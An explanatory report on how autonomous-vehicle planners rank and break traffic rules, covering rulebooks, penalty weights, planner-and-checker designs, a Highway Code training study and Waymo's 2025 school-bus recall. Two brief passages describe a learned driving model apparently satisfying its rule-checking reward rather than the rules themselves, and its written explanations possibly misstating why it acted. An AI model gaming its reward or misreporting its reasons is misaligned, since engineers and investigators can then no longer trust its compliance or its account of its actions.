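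Ordinary logic shows only whether a car obeyed a rule. Signal temporal logic, which this planner uses, also scores how well the car obeyed the rule or how badly it broke it. For the rule "stay in the lane at every moment", the standard score is the smallest distance between the car and the lane boundary during the manoeuvre. If the car goes half a metre over the line at its worst moment, the score is −0.5.

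This score doesn't measure how long the violation lasts. A car that goes half a metre over the line and returns gets the same score as one that stays there, so Halder and colleagues add a term for duration. A score based only on duration also failed in their simulation, where a car moved aside for an ambulance, drove off the road and didn't return to its lane.

### Explicit exceptions

Suppose the car behind the stalled van can wait, pass at once, or pass after a gap in oncoming traffic opens. The table gives invented scores for each option, and lower is better in every column. A collision risk of 0.0005 is 1 in 2,000.

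| Option | Collision risk | Metres over the line | Seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Pass at once | 0.0005 | 3 | 8 |
| Pass after a gap | 0 | 3 | 20 |

The simplest method is to write the exception into the rule. For example, a programmer can add "unless the obstacle ahead is stationary and the oncoming lane is clear" to the rule "do not cross a solid line". The software then tests each option against the amended rule. If a stationary obstacle blocks the lane while other traffic is approaching, the software rejects passing immediately but allows the car to pass once the oncoming lane is clear.

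An auditor can read an exception like this and compare it with the traffic code. But the exception permits the car to pass without requiring it to, so the software needs another way to choose between passing and waiting.

Exceptions also cover only the situations somebody thought of. An exception for stationary vehicles doesn't apply to a street sweeper moving at 2 km/h, so the car has to follow it. The programmer could add a clause for slow vehicles, then another for slow vehicles near a junction, but ten yes-or-no facts about a scene can combine in 1,024 ways. Halder and colleagues consider listing every combination of conflicting rules cumbersome and often intractable, so their method resolves conflicts while the car is driving.

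### Weighted penalties

With weighted penalties, the software multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and selects the option with the lowest total. Suppose the weights are 10,000 for collision risk, 20 for each metre over the line and 1 for each second lost:

- Wait: 0 + 0 + 120 = 120
- Pass at once: 5 + 60 + 8 = 73
- Pass after a gap: 0 + 60 + 20 = 80

The car passes at once, taking a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision to save 12 seconds, though perhaps nobody intended this. Even a weight of 10,000 makes a certain collision only as bad as 10,000 lost seconds, which is less than three hours.

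Raising the weight on collisions above 24,000 would make passing after a gap the best option, but the result would still depend on the other figures. If the software predicted that the van would move in 70 seconds, the car would wait under the original weights, because 70 is lower than 73 and 80. An engineer who tunes the weights for one street can't be sure how they will work on the next. Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret.

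Penalties have the advantage of scaling with the size of each effect. Going two centimetres over a line incurs a much smaller penalty than going three metres over, so a car can accept the smaller breach to give a cyclist more room.

### Strict priority and rulebooks

A strict priority order prevents a small saving in time from outweighing a collision risk. The software compares the options on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

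Suppose the software compares collision risk first, then metres over the line, then seconds lost. It rejects passing at once because that option has the highest collision risk. The other two options both have zero risk, so it compares metres over the line and chooses waiting, which has 0 metres against 3, without ever considering the delay. It reaches the same result each time it plans again, so the car waits until the van moves, however long that takes.

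Combining the priority order with the explicit exception solves this problem. While the van is stationary and the oncoming lane is clear, the metres over the line count as zero. Waiting for a gap and then passing therefore scores (0, 0, 20), and staying behind the van scores (0, 0, 120). Passing at once still ranks last because of its collision risk, so the car waits for a gap and then passes.

The designer could instead rank avoiding delay above not crossing the line. Halder and colleagues do this in their example of a broken-down vehicle, and their simulated car passes it and returns to its lane. But if that ranking applied everywhere, a car would cross a solid line to save one second whenever the collision risks were equal. In the longer list of 12 rules they use for realistic traffic, staying in the lane ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last. With that list, a car behind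 the van would apparently stay behind it.

A rulebook generalises a priority order. Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in 2019, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) sets out the definition. Each rule is a function that gives zero for full compliance and a larger number for a worse violation. Rules can use different measures, such as impact energy for collisions and metres for lane keeping. One rule can rank above another, rank equally with it, or have no ranking relative to it, as in Wongpiromsarn's example of protecting property and protecting animals.

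Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule that A violates more, there is a more important rule that A violates less. This test can't produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But it can leave the software with several paths, none better than the others, so the designer still needs a way to pick one.

Strict priority also gives too much importance to tiny differences. Suppose the software estimates the collision risk of passing after a gap at one in a million and the risk of waiting at zero. The car will wait, even with the exception, because the collision risks, which are compared first, are no longer tied. If the software instead estimates that waiting is slightly riskier than passing, because another car might hit it from behind, the car will cross the line for a safety benefit too small to measure.

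Halder and colleagues deal with this by sorting violations into bands. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h can fall into the same band, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls into a much worse one. Bands also make it possible to express a strict order as a single sum. In their example of the broken-down vehicle, the collision score is 0 or 1, the score for lack of progress runs from 0 to 6, and the lane score runs from 0 to 3. The total is:

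32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + lane

The worst lane score adds 3, which is less than one step of progress. The worst scores for progress and lane together add 27, which is less than one collision. So no benefit on lower-ranked rules can outweigh a higher-ranked one. In the example, the best path round the vehicle scores 5, a path that stays in the lane scores 20 and one that collides scores 48. A drawback of the bands is that when two paths fall into the same band on an important rule, the software chooses between them using a less important rule, even if one path is slightly worse on the important one.

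### Uncertain outcomes

These methods need a score for each option, but the car doesn't know what other people will do, and its own movements can affect them. Wongpiromsarn extends rulebooks to handle this in four steps:

1. For each path the car could take, list how other people might respond and how likely each response is.
2. Calculate how badly the car would violate each rule in each case.
3. Reduce these results to one risk figure per rule, such as the average or the worst case, and count it as zero if it is below a chosen threshold.
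4. Compare the paths using the priority order.

The main example is a car driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Somebody might step into the road, and this becomes more likely if the car slows down, because a pedestrian may think it is giving way. The measure of a collision is the square of the impact speed. Wongpiromsarn chose all the probabilities by hand.

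| What the car does | Chance someone enters the road | Impact speed if so | Average collision score | Worst collision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 | 225 |
| Brakes gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 2% | No collision | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its speed and moves 1 metre out of its lane | 0.1% | No collision | 0 | 0 |

Braking gently is nearly eight times as bad as keeping the same speed when the options are compared by average harm, because an impact is ten times as likely and would be only slightly slower. It is the better option when only the worst case counts, since the impact would be slower.

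The priority order puts avoiding a collision first and lane keeping second, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. This order can justify four different actions, depending on what the designer tolerates. If the designer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car should keep going. With a stricter limit on collisions and no tolerance for leaving the lane, the car should brake hard. If the designer tolerates a metre outside the lane, the car should move over. If the designer judges actions by their worst case and accepts an impact at 13.2 m/s but not at 15 m/s, the car should brake gently.

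Thresholds also help with the stalled van. If the designer treats any collision risk below 1 in 100,000 as zero, a one-in-a-million difference in risk no longer keeps the car waiting, but passing at once still exceeds the threshold. However, a risk that sounds small for one car can still lead to collisions across a fleet. If the fleet of 3,000 cars made 156,000 crossings a year, each with a risk just below the threshold, it could have one or two collisions a year. The company would also struggle to show that its cars meet the threshold. To be 95% confident that they do, it would need about 300,000 crossings without a collision, or nearly two years of driving.

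### Is the software fast enough for a vehicle?

A planner has to repeat these comparisons several times a second. Wongpiromsarn worked through the pedestrian example by hand and did not run it on a vehicle or in a simulator, so the example doesn't show how quickly a computer could make the comparisons. Two other studies from 2026 measured computing times.

Halder and colleagues, including engineers from the car-parts maker ZF, tested their planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. The usual way to follow a strict ranking of rules is to optimise for one rule at a time, without worsening the result for any higher-ranked rule. This took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Combining the rules into a single sum took 0.38 seconds and gave almost identical results in the scenarios that both methods solved.

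That is a large improvement, but planning still takes 0.38 seconds, and the planner divides time into steps of 0.2 seconds. A car that needs a new plan after each step would wait almost twice as long as it should. At 50 km/h, it would travel more than five metres while it waited. The team measured the planning time on a powerful workstation and has not yet tested the planner on a road.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that comes closer to planning as fast as a vehicle needs. Most of the team works for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, though they stress that this is research and not a production system. The controller plans three seconds ahead and makes a new plan ten times a second. It sorts its rules into four tiers, with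 safety first, then regulation, comfort and efficiency.

The controller runs faster because it doesn't enforce strict priority between tiers. Instead, it penalizes violations and gives each higher tier a much larger weight. A large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one, and even collision avoidance is a penalty rather than an absolute limit. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are fixed. Each penalty is also proportional to the square of the violation, so very small violations add almost nothing. If going one metre over a line adds 100 points, going ten centimetres over adds only 1.

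The team tested the controller on 150 scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data, replayed in a simulator where the other vehicles reacted to the car. A typical plan took 28 milliseconds to compute, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. The team then set a limit of 90 milliseconds, after which the software had to use the best plan it had found by then. This cut the slowest time to 104 milliseconds, slightly more than the 100 milliseconds available.

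About one plan in eight reached the time limit before it was finished, mostly in the hardest scenes. Some of these plans were physically impossible, and in the worst case the planned position was 15.5 metres from where the car could have been. The team fixed this by taking only the steering and acceleration from the plan and recalculating where they would take the car. The resulting movement is always physically possible but may not be the best.

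Across 16 safety and traffic rules, the controller's average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface. Twelve of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including the one on stop signs, had no term of their own in the controller. The software also received the exact position of everything around it and used the recorded human path as a weak guide, which a car on a new trip would not have.

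In every planning cycle, the controller logs how far it relaxed each of the rules it handles. After a car passes a stalled van, an engineer could check the log to see whether the controller relaxed only the rule about the line or the collision rule as well.

| Study | Test | Time to make a plan | Evidence from a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues (February) | 227 types of simulated scene, plus human judgments of paths in 92 scenes | Not a planner | None |
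| Wongpiromsarn (March) | One example worked by hand | Not measured | None |
| Halder and colleagues (April) | 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios | 0.38 seconds on average | None |
| Hajieghrary and colleagues (July) | 150 scenes from recorded driving, replayed in a simulator | Typically 0.028 seconds, at most 0.104 with the time limit | Human driving data only |

On this evidence, software can already compare rules fast enough for most driving if the designer accepts penalties for breaking rules instead of a strict order of priority. None of these studies has shown this on a vehicle's own computer, with real sensors and a guaranteed response time.

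### Who sets the order?

Somebody has to decide how important each rule is. Chang and colleagues calculate that their 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, far too many for anyone to review, so they sort the rules into seven groups, such as "safety-critical" and "passenger comfort", and rank those instead. They expect the ranking to change with the situation. An ambulance on duty may put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should rank keeping its distance higher.

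The team compared its standard order with human preferences from an existing dataset of 92 scenes. The order matched the human preference on 80.9% of the pairs of paths. That is close to the best possible result, because a typical individual agreed with the overall human preference only about 84% of the time. Choosing a separate order for each scene raised the match to about 86%, but some improvement was inevitable because the team chose each order using people's answers for that scene.

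One of these scenes shows how a fixed order can fail when its rules don't account for who caused a problem. Several pedestrians come close to the car, and the standard order favours changing lanes to give them more room. Most people preferred the car to stay on course, because the pedestrians had created the problem and an abrupt manoeuvre could confuse others.

These results don't show what to do about the stalled van. The team could not use the dataset to test the rules on progress and comfort, so it never asked people how much delay would justify crossing a line. A rule order that matches human preferences also isn't necessarily safe or legal. If most drivers like to pass cyclists too closely, an order based on their preferences could reproduce the habit.

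Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write a rulebook for judging trips afterwards, and that the manufacturer could then add measures of risk for use while driving. This division sounds sensible because a regulator is more accountable than a software team, but a regulator that fixed only the order of the rules would leave most of the decision to the manufacturer. In the pedestrian example, the same order led to four different actions depending on the risk measure and the thresholds. The regulator would therefore also have to set the thresholds or require the manufacturer to publish and defend them. Advocates of a publicly set goal function want much the same for its weights.

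A car's priorities are hard to work out just by watching it. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and they interpret this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The software may instead have treated the puddle as a hazard, since deep water can make a car lose grip. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need the scores and the order of priorities that the software used.

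A human can also approve individual decisions. Halder and colleagues intend their planner to run only when the car can't find a path that satisfies every rule. They recommend that a safety operator or a separate checking program approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, they recommend that the car fall back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. In an emergency, only a checking program could respond quickly enough, and it would need its own standard for which violations to approve.

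### What perception errors do to a correct rule

The exception for the stalled van applies only if the van has broken down and the oncoming lane is clear. If the software misjudges either condition, it can do something dangerous even if the rule is perfectly written.

Suppose a car stops behind a stationary vehicle 1,000 times. In 50 cases the vehicle has broken down, and in the other 950 it is in a queue. The car's software recognises 98% of the breakdowns but also wrongly classifies 2% of the queued vehicles as broken down. The car will try to pass 49 broken-down vehicles and 19 queued ones, so more than a quarter of its attempts will be mistakes.

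Waiting can reduce this error without better cameras. If 95% of the queued vehicles move within a minute, and the software applies the exception only after that minute, it will wrongly try to pass only about one queued vehicle. However, the car will also wait an extra minute behind every van that has broken down.

An error about the oncoming lane is more dangerous. Suppose a motorcycle is approaching one in every 20 times the car checks whether it can pass, and the car's sensors miss one motorcycle in 1,000. The car would pull out in front of a motorcycle about once in 20,000 checks. A fleet that made 156,000 checks a year would do so about eight times.

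The collision risk of passing after a gap should therefore be 0.00005, not zero. With the original weights, this adds half a point to the total, and the choice stays the same. With a strict order and a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the car waits. But neither method accounts for missed motorcycles if the software records an apparently empty lane as having no risk. The company has to measure how often its sensors miss a motorcycle at that distance, in daylight and at night, and include the result in the score.

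Errors in the probabilities matter in the same way. In Wongpiromsarn's example, the car may keep its speed if it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. If the true chance that somebody steps out is 2 in 1,000, the same rule would require a different action, but software using the lower estimate would not change its plan.

A safety filter that relies on the same sensor data would miss the motorcycle too, but a different type of sensor might detect it.

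If a car crosses the line and pulls out in front of a motorcycle, the record of relaxed rules will show a deliberate and apparently justified crossing. To distinguish that choice from the mistake of pulling out in front of the motorcycle, investigators need the original sensor data as well as the software's description of the scene.

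## How are these decisions combined in one driving system?

Before it passes a stalled van, a driving system does more than compare rules. Other components detect a cyclist in the oncoming lane, interpret the passenger's instructions, request approval from remote staff and stop the car if something goes wrong. The car can still do the wrong thing even if every component works as its engineers intended, because the outcome also depends on which components can overrule the others.

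*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) divides autonomy into five functions. Perception interprets the sensor data, and reflection uses the result to build a model of the surroundings. Goal management chooses goals, planning works out how to achieve them, and self-adaptation adjusts both through learning and reasoning. A human can perform any of these functions for the machine. When a technical supervisor in Germany approves a path across a solid line, the car still perceives and plans, but the human takes over part of goal management.

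In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) puts a store of knowledge at the centre of the system. It contains physical constraints, which no action can violate; norms such as traffic rules, which the car can violate at the risk of a penalty; and a value system for weighing costs, benefits and risks. On this account, breaking a norm is justified when the value system favours it. But in his step-by-step walkthrough of a self-driving car's decisions, Sifakis rules out running a red light before applying the value system. He uses the value system only to choose among the remaining actions, so a car built this way could never choose to break a norm, even when that would be justified.

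### Modules in sequence

In the simplest design, perception, prediction, planning and control run one after another. The planner decides whether to break a rule or refuse a request, because no other module compares possible actions.

Engineers can inspect what each module passed to the next, but the planner can use only the information it receives. If perception outputs "stationary vehicle" and leaves out the raised bonnet, the planner can't determine that the van has broken down. If perception misses the cyclist, no later module will detect him.

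Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that adds legal advice to the sequence. It looks up the traffic laws for the scene, and a language model interprets them for the planner and writes an explanation. The system could help the planner with an unfamiliar rule, but the planner still depends on perception to identify the scene.

### An arbiter choosing between behaviours

Engineers can also build several behaviours, such as following the lane, passing an obstacle and pulling over, and let an arbiter choose between them. *Mosaic* (2026) describes an arbiter that chooses between a rule-based planner and a learned one. Before the arbiter accepts the best proposal, a verifier checks whether the path would lead to a collision that would be the car's fault. If so, the arbiter discards the proposal and tries the next one. The software can trace every rejection to a particular planner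 and reason.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each behaviour to submit a fail-safe path along with its planned path. A verifier checks that the planned path is physically possible and obeys the traffic rules. It then checks that the fail-safe path avoids every place that other road users could reach under worst-case assumptions.

In this design, crossing a solid line can be a separate behaviour, available only after the van has stood still for a minute and an operator has approved the crossing. An auditor can easily find and read those conditions. However, the arbiter can select only from behaviours that somebody has built, and the verifier must include the same exception or it will reject the crossing.

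### A planner and an independent checker

In a planner-and-checker design, one component proposes a path and another decides whether the car may follow it. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this architecture as a high-performance controller with a verified backup that takes over when safety is threatened. The planner can be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, as long as engineers can verify the checker and the backup.

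*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version in which a selector can approve the planner's commands, reject them or switch to a fallback that brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The planner decides whether to propose breaking a rule, and the checker can only allow or forbid it.

A checker is useful only if it has the right information. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) compares several designs. A checker that uses the planner's model of the road can catch a badly planned path, but not a cyclist missing from that model. A checker with its own perception may detect the cyclist, but it may also detect an object that isn't there and make the car brake hard.

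In one study of test drives in which the automation disengaged, only 14% of the disengagements came from faults. Another 69% came from functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. A second copy of the same software would probably fail in the same way in that situation.

The fallback can also be dangerous, because many fallbacks only brake, even where stopping is unsafe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, requires a fallback to keep the car safe throughout the manoeuvre as well as at the end. Engineers can prove that software switches to the fallback when it should, but extending that proof to a car making an emergency stop at high speed is much harder.

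Hanselaar and colleagues propose running several complete driving systems in parallel and testing each one's path against every system's model of the road. If the preferred system plans something dangerous, the car switches to another that can continue the journey. The car makes an emergency manoeuvre only if no system has a safe path and the last moment to intervene is close. In their simulations, this design was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted automated driving less often.

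### A learned network with traffic rules

An end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn sensor data into driving actions. The network has no identifiable component that decides when to break a rule. Developers can add rules by rewarding the network for obeying them during training or by checking its output while the car is driving.

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) added parts of the UK Highway Code while training a driving model. The model receives a front-camera image, a text description of the car's state and a navigation instruction. It outputs throttle, steering and a written explanation.

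The model first learned to imitate an automated driver, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. This version was the baseline. The team then improved it with reinforcement learning, which repeated these steps:

1. The software generates four possible actions for an image and predicts where each would take the car.
2. A separate vision-language model identifies facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian.
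3. A logic program checks each action against rules on safe speed, following distance and slowing down for people who have priority.
4. Each action scores +1 for every applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for every one it violates. The software averages these scores, adds a small bonus for compliance and subtracts a penalty for differing from the automated driver's action.

The team tested the models on about 3,600 images not used in training. The best version raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. It always slowed down for people who had priority, which the baseline never did. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%, a sign that the automated driver had itself often broken that rule. Following distance improved much less, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1.

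These results show that the model learned to satisfy the logic program, which is not quite the same as obeying the Highway Code. The same checks that rewarded the model in training also scored it in the test. If the vision-language model fails to detect a pedestrian, the program will not record a failure to give way. The car only has to start slowing down to pass the priority check.

The model may also have learned to brake more in general. Driving more slowly makes all three rules easier to follow, and the reward had no term for completing the trip. The best version braked in 38.7% of its decisions when driving straight, compared with about 30% for the other two versions trained with the rules.

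Dagda and colleagues also retrained the best version, removing one rule from the reward each time. Without the priority rule, the rate of priority violations rose from 0% to 6.1%. But that rate also rose to 5.4% when they removed the speed rule instead, so it's hard to tell how much each rule contributed.

The team tested the model only on recorded images, so it never drove a car, even in the simulator. None of the three rules included an exception for a stalled van or an emergency. Most importantly, the rules influenced only the training, so the logic program would not be running to stop the finished model from driving through an occupied crossing.

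### What developers have published

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data for immediate reactions. The slow part, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round when another vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane.

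A separate layer checks the model's paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" that tests paths against physical constraints and traffic laws. Neither post explains how the layer treats a path that breaks a traffic law for a good reason, or how often it rejects a path. According to the 2025 post, the learned model generates both the car's path and signals for validating it, so the layer may not be fully independent of the model.

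NVIDIA also combines an end-to-end system, which runs its Alpamayo vision-language-action model, with a safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning. Alpamayo 1.5's poor results in the Language2Drive tests show why a second system is needed, although those tests covered the model rather than NVIDIA's complete product.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology, describes a design with three parts. For example, a "primary" predicts where the lane is, a "guardian" judges whether that prediction is valid, and a "fallback" makes its own prediction for use if the guardian rejects the first. A wrong result requires at least two of the three to fail. If each fails independently once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million:

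3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

The calculation holds only if the three parts fail independently. If low sun makes all three fail in one case in 10,000, the combination fails at least 100 times in a million cases, more than thirty times the calculated rate.

Other developers also combine learning with rules. GM's *Compound AI* describes a design in which reinforcement learning can penalise collisions and boundary violations during training, much as Dagda and colleagues rewarded compliance with the Highway Code. Sifakis likewise sees a shift from single end-to-end networks towards modular designs. The company accounts describe how engineers want the systems to work, but they also promote products and don't compare the designs on the same roads.

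### The van and the cyclist

The following system is invented, but most of its parts come from the published designs. A car has stopped behind a broken-down van. Passing the van takes 5.8 seconds, assuming the same distance and acceleration as in the German example.

| Component | Receives | Outputs | May veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensor data | Positions and speeds of the van and other road users | Nothing |
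| Language model | The passenger's words | A request to pass the van | A request it classifies as unsafe |
| Remote operator | Video and the proposed path | Permission to cross the line, or a refusal | The crossing |
| Planner | Perception data, the request and the permission | A ranked list of paths | Paths that break a higher-priority rule |
| Checker | Each path, the permission and data from separate sensors | Acceptance, or rejection with a reason | Any path |
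| Selector | The paths and the checker's results | One path for the steering and brakes | Nothing |
| Fallback | Data from the separate sensors | A path to a safe stop | Nothing |

The passenger says "go round it", and the language model turns this into a request to the planner. The request conveys what the passenger wants but doesn't authorise the car to cross the line. The planner finds no lawful way to continue, so it sends the operator a path across the line. The operator sees an empty lane on the video and approves the path ten seconds later. This approval lifts the ban on crossing the line, but only for this van and this path.

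By then, a cyclist has come into view 45 metres ahead, riding towards the car at 20 km/h. The planner predicts that he will slow down and proposes pulling out, but the checker assumes that he will keep his speed. It calculates that he and the car would meet after 4.9 seconds, almost a second before the car is back in its lane, so it rejects the path and logs the reason. The selector takes the next path on the list, which keeps the car behind the van. The car is already stationary, so it doesn't need the fallback.

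The checker has to predict far enough ahead to cover the whole manoeuvre. *Mosaic*'s verifier checks for collisions within the next two seconds, so it would accept the path at first and detect the collision only after the car had been moving for 2.9 seconds. If the car then braked at 4 m/s², it would stop in the oncoming lane about 14 metres in front of the cyclist.

The cyclist passes the car about eight seconds after the rejection. The planner submits the path again, and the checker tests it against new sensor data. The car still needs 105 metres of clear road in case a motorcycle is coming. The operator's permission is still valid if the van and the path are the same, but the planner must request permission again if the new path swings out further because the van's door has opened.

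The system keeps checking while the car passes the van. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes safety guards that monitor a manoeuvre and can make the car brake or plan again if a hazard appears. But braking beside the van would leave the car in the oncoming lane. The checker should therefore accept the path only if, at every point along it, the car can safely finish passing or pull back.

The permission ends once the car is back in its own lane. In *AutoAgent0*, normal driving resumes only when a normal path passes the check. If none does, the system looks for another recovery path and brakes if it can't find one. This braking doesn't have to pass the check, so there is less assurance that it is safe.

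### How sound components fail together

A checker may lack an exception that the planner uses. Suppose the planner may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down vehicle, but the checker rejects every path across one. The car will stay stuck behind the vehicle even though both components are working correctly, because the checker will reject the crossing each time the planner proposes it.

Engineers can fix this by giving both components the same list of exceptions, but then the checker won't catch errors in the list, such as an exception that wrongly allows the car to pass vehicles in a queue. It is safer to share the permission to cross the line but keep the checker's collision test separate. A faulty exception could then make the car break the rule, but the checker would still stop it from pulling out in front of a detected cyclist.

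Two fallbacks can also deadlock, each waiting for the other. If two driverless cars meet at the van from opposite directions, and the fallback in each is to stop until the other has gone, neither will move. A deadlock can also happen inside one car if the fallback keeps control until the planner offers a safe path, but the planner doesn't plan until it has control again. To prevent this, the planner can keep proposing paths while the fallback is in control. Two cars can use the right-of-way rules to decide which goes first, with a time limit after which one of them requests help.

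If the planner and the checker use the same perception data, they can make the same error. When glare hides a cyclist from their shared sensors, the planner proposes a path through the cyclist and the checker accepts it. The log then shows two approvals, but the second adds no evidence that the path is clear. Separate sensors reduce this risk but cause more false alarms. Hanselaar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the planner uses only the space that both perception systems classify as free. This avoids many sudden stops but makes the car drive more cautiously.

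Finally, the software may treat a human's approval as proof of safety. The operator approved the crossing before the cyclist appeared. If the selector counted her approval as a pass from the checker, the car would pull out towards him. A mistaken answer, like the one at the school bus in Austin, can have the same effect. The system should record permission to break the rule separately from the finding that the road is clear, and require both.

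### Learning or explicit rules?

The designs differ in how well investigators can explain a decision afterwards and in how they respond to situations that nobody foresaw.

| Design | What investigators can recover | What happens in an unforeseen situation |
|---|---|---|
| Modules in sequence | What each module passed to the next | The planner can use only the facts and options its programmers included |
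| Arbiter | Which behaviour proposed each path, and why the verifier rejected it | The car can switch behaviours but can't invent one |
| Planner and checker | The reason for each veto, but not always why the planner proposed the path | The planner may find a new solution, and the checker may reject it |
| Learned network with rules only in training | The inputs, the action and perhaps a written explanation | The network may respond well or badly, and no rule check catches an error |

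The best argument for end-to-end learning is that engineers can't list everything that matters. A raised bonnet, a driver on the phone and a warning triangle all suggest the van won't move soon. A network can learn to use such clues even if nobody named them, whereas a modular system may discard them before planning begins. Waymo argues that large learned models avoid "brittle human priors" and a collection of specialised modules becomes impossible to maintain.

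Another advantage of learning from drivers is that their behavior includes exceptions the traffic code leaves out. People cross solid lines to pass stalled vehicles, so a network that imitates them may learn to do the same. But it can't distinguish sensible exceptions from bad habits unless somebody labels them. The baseline in the Highway Code study copied an automated driver that often went too fast on ice.

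Explicit rules make such errors easier to find and correct. *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some "Rule Breaking"*, by the car-parts maker Aptiv, argues for a hierarchy of rules that lets a car cross solid markings to pass a double-parked truck. Aptiv says this approach can be adapted to other countries without retraining the whole system. If a legislature changes when drivers may cross a line, an engineer can edit the rule and show exactly what changed.

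A learned system can write an explanation too, but the explanation may not state the real cause of the action. The model that Dagda and colleagues trained produces its text and its driving action through separate output layers, so it could write that it is slowing for a pedestrian while it accelerates. A checker's log is more reliable because it records the test that the path failed.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argued against relying on a single network because even the best AI models make things up and a car can't refresh the page and try again. This is a good reason to check a network's output, but it doesn't show that the checker should enforce every traffic rule without exception. A checker that did would stop even an excellent planner from mounting an empty kerb to let an ambulance through.

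The checker should therefore always reject a path that it expects to cause an avoidable collision. It should allow a path that breaks a traffic rule only if the planner supplies a recognised exception or an operator's permission, which the checker can verify and log. The recognised exceptions must include swerving into an empty lane to avoid a crash when there is no time to ask an operator.

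## What violations have occurred on public roads, and who answers for them?

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly yielded to stopped school buses and then drove past them while the buses' red lights were still flashing. They did so because their software wrongly classified the taxis as blocking the road and gave clearing it priority over waiting for the bus.

Waymo explained that fault in unusual detail. For many other violations, the public record doesn't show whether the car failed to see something, made a bad decision, followed a human's mistake or broke a rule on purpose.

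### The school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off and then the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of it, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

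The Austin school district documented 19 similar violations. KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), citing the district's letter, reports that in one of them a Waymo drove past the bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car and while the pupil was still in the road. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September event an "edge case". That description is strange, since all 50 states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus.

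Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing dated 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The software then determined that some cars yielding to a school bus were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on to clear the way.

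By this account, the violations were planning errors rather than perception failures, because the cars had detected the buses and begun to yield. The software then chose to move rather than wait, which makes these cases look a little like deliberate departures from the rules. But moving didn't help the buses, since a waiting car doesn't delay a bus that is stopped to let children off. It is also unclear from the filing whether the planner identified the move as illegal.

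Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The December recall was therefore a formal notice about a fault Waymo believed it had already fixed. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

By 5 December, Austin's schools had counted 20 violations and Atlanta's six, and the twentieth Austin citation came after Waymo's software update, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo declined. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)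 that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, but his statement included no rates for the cars or for human drivers.

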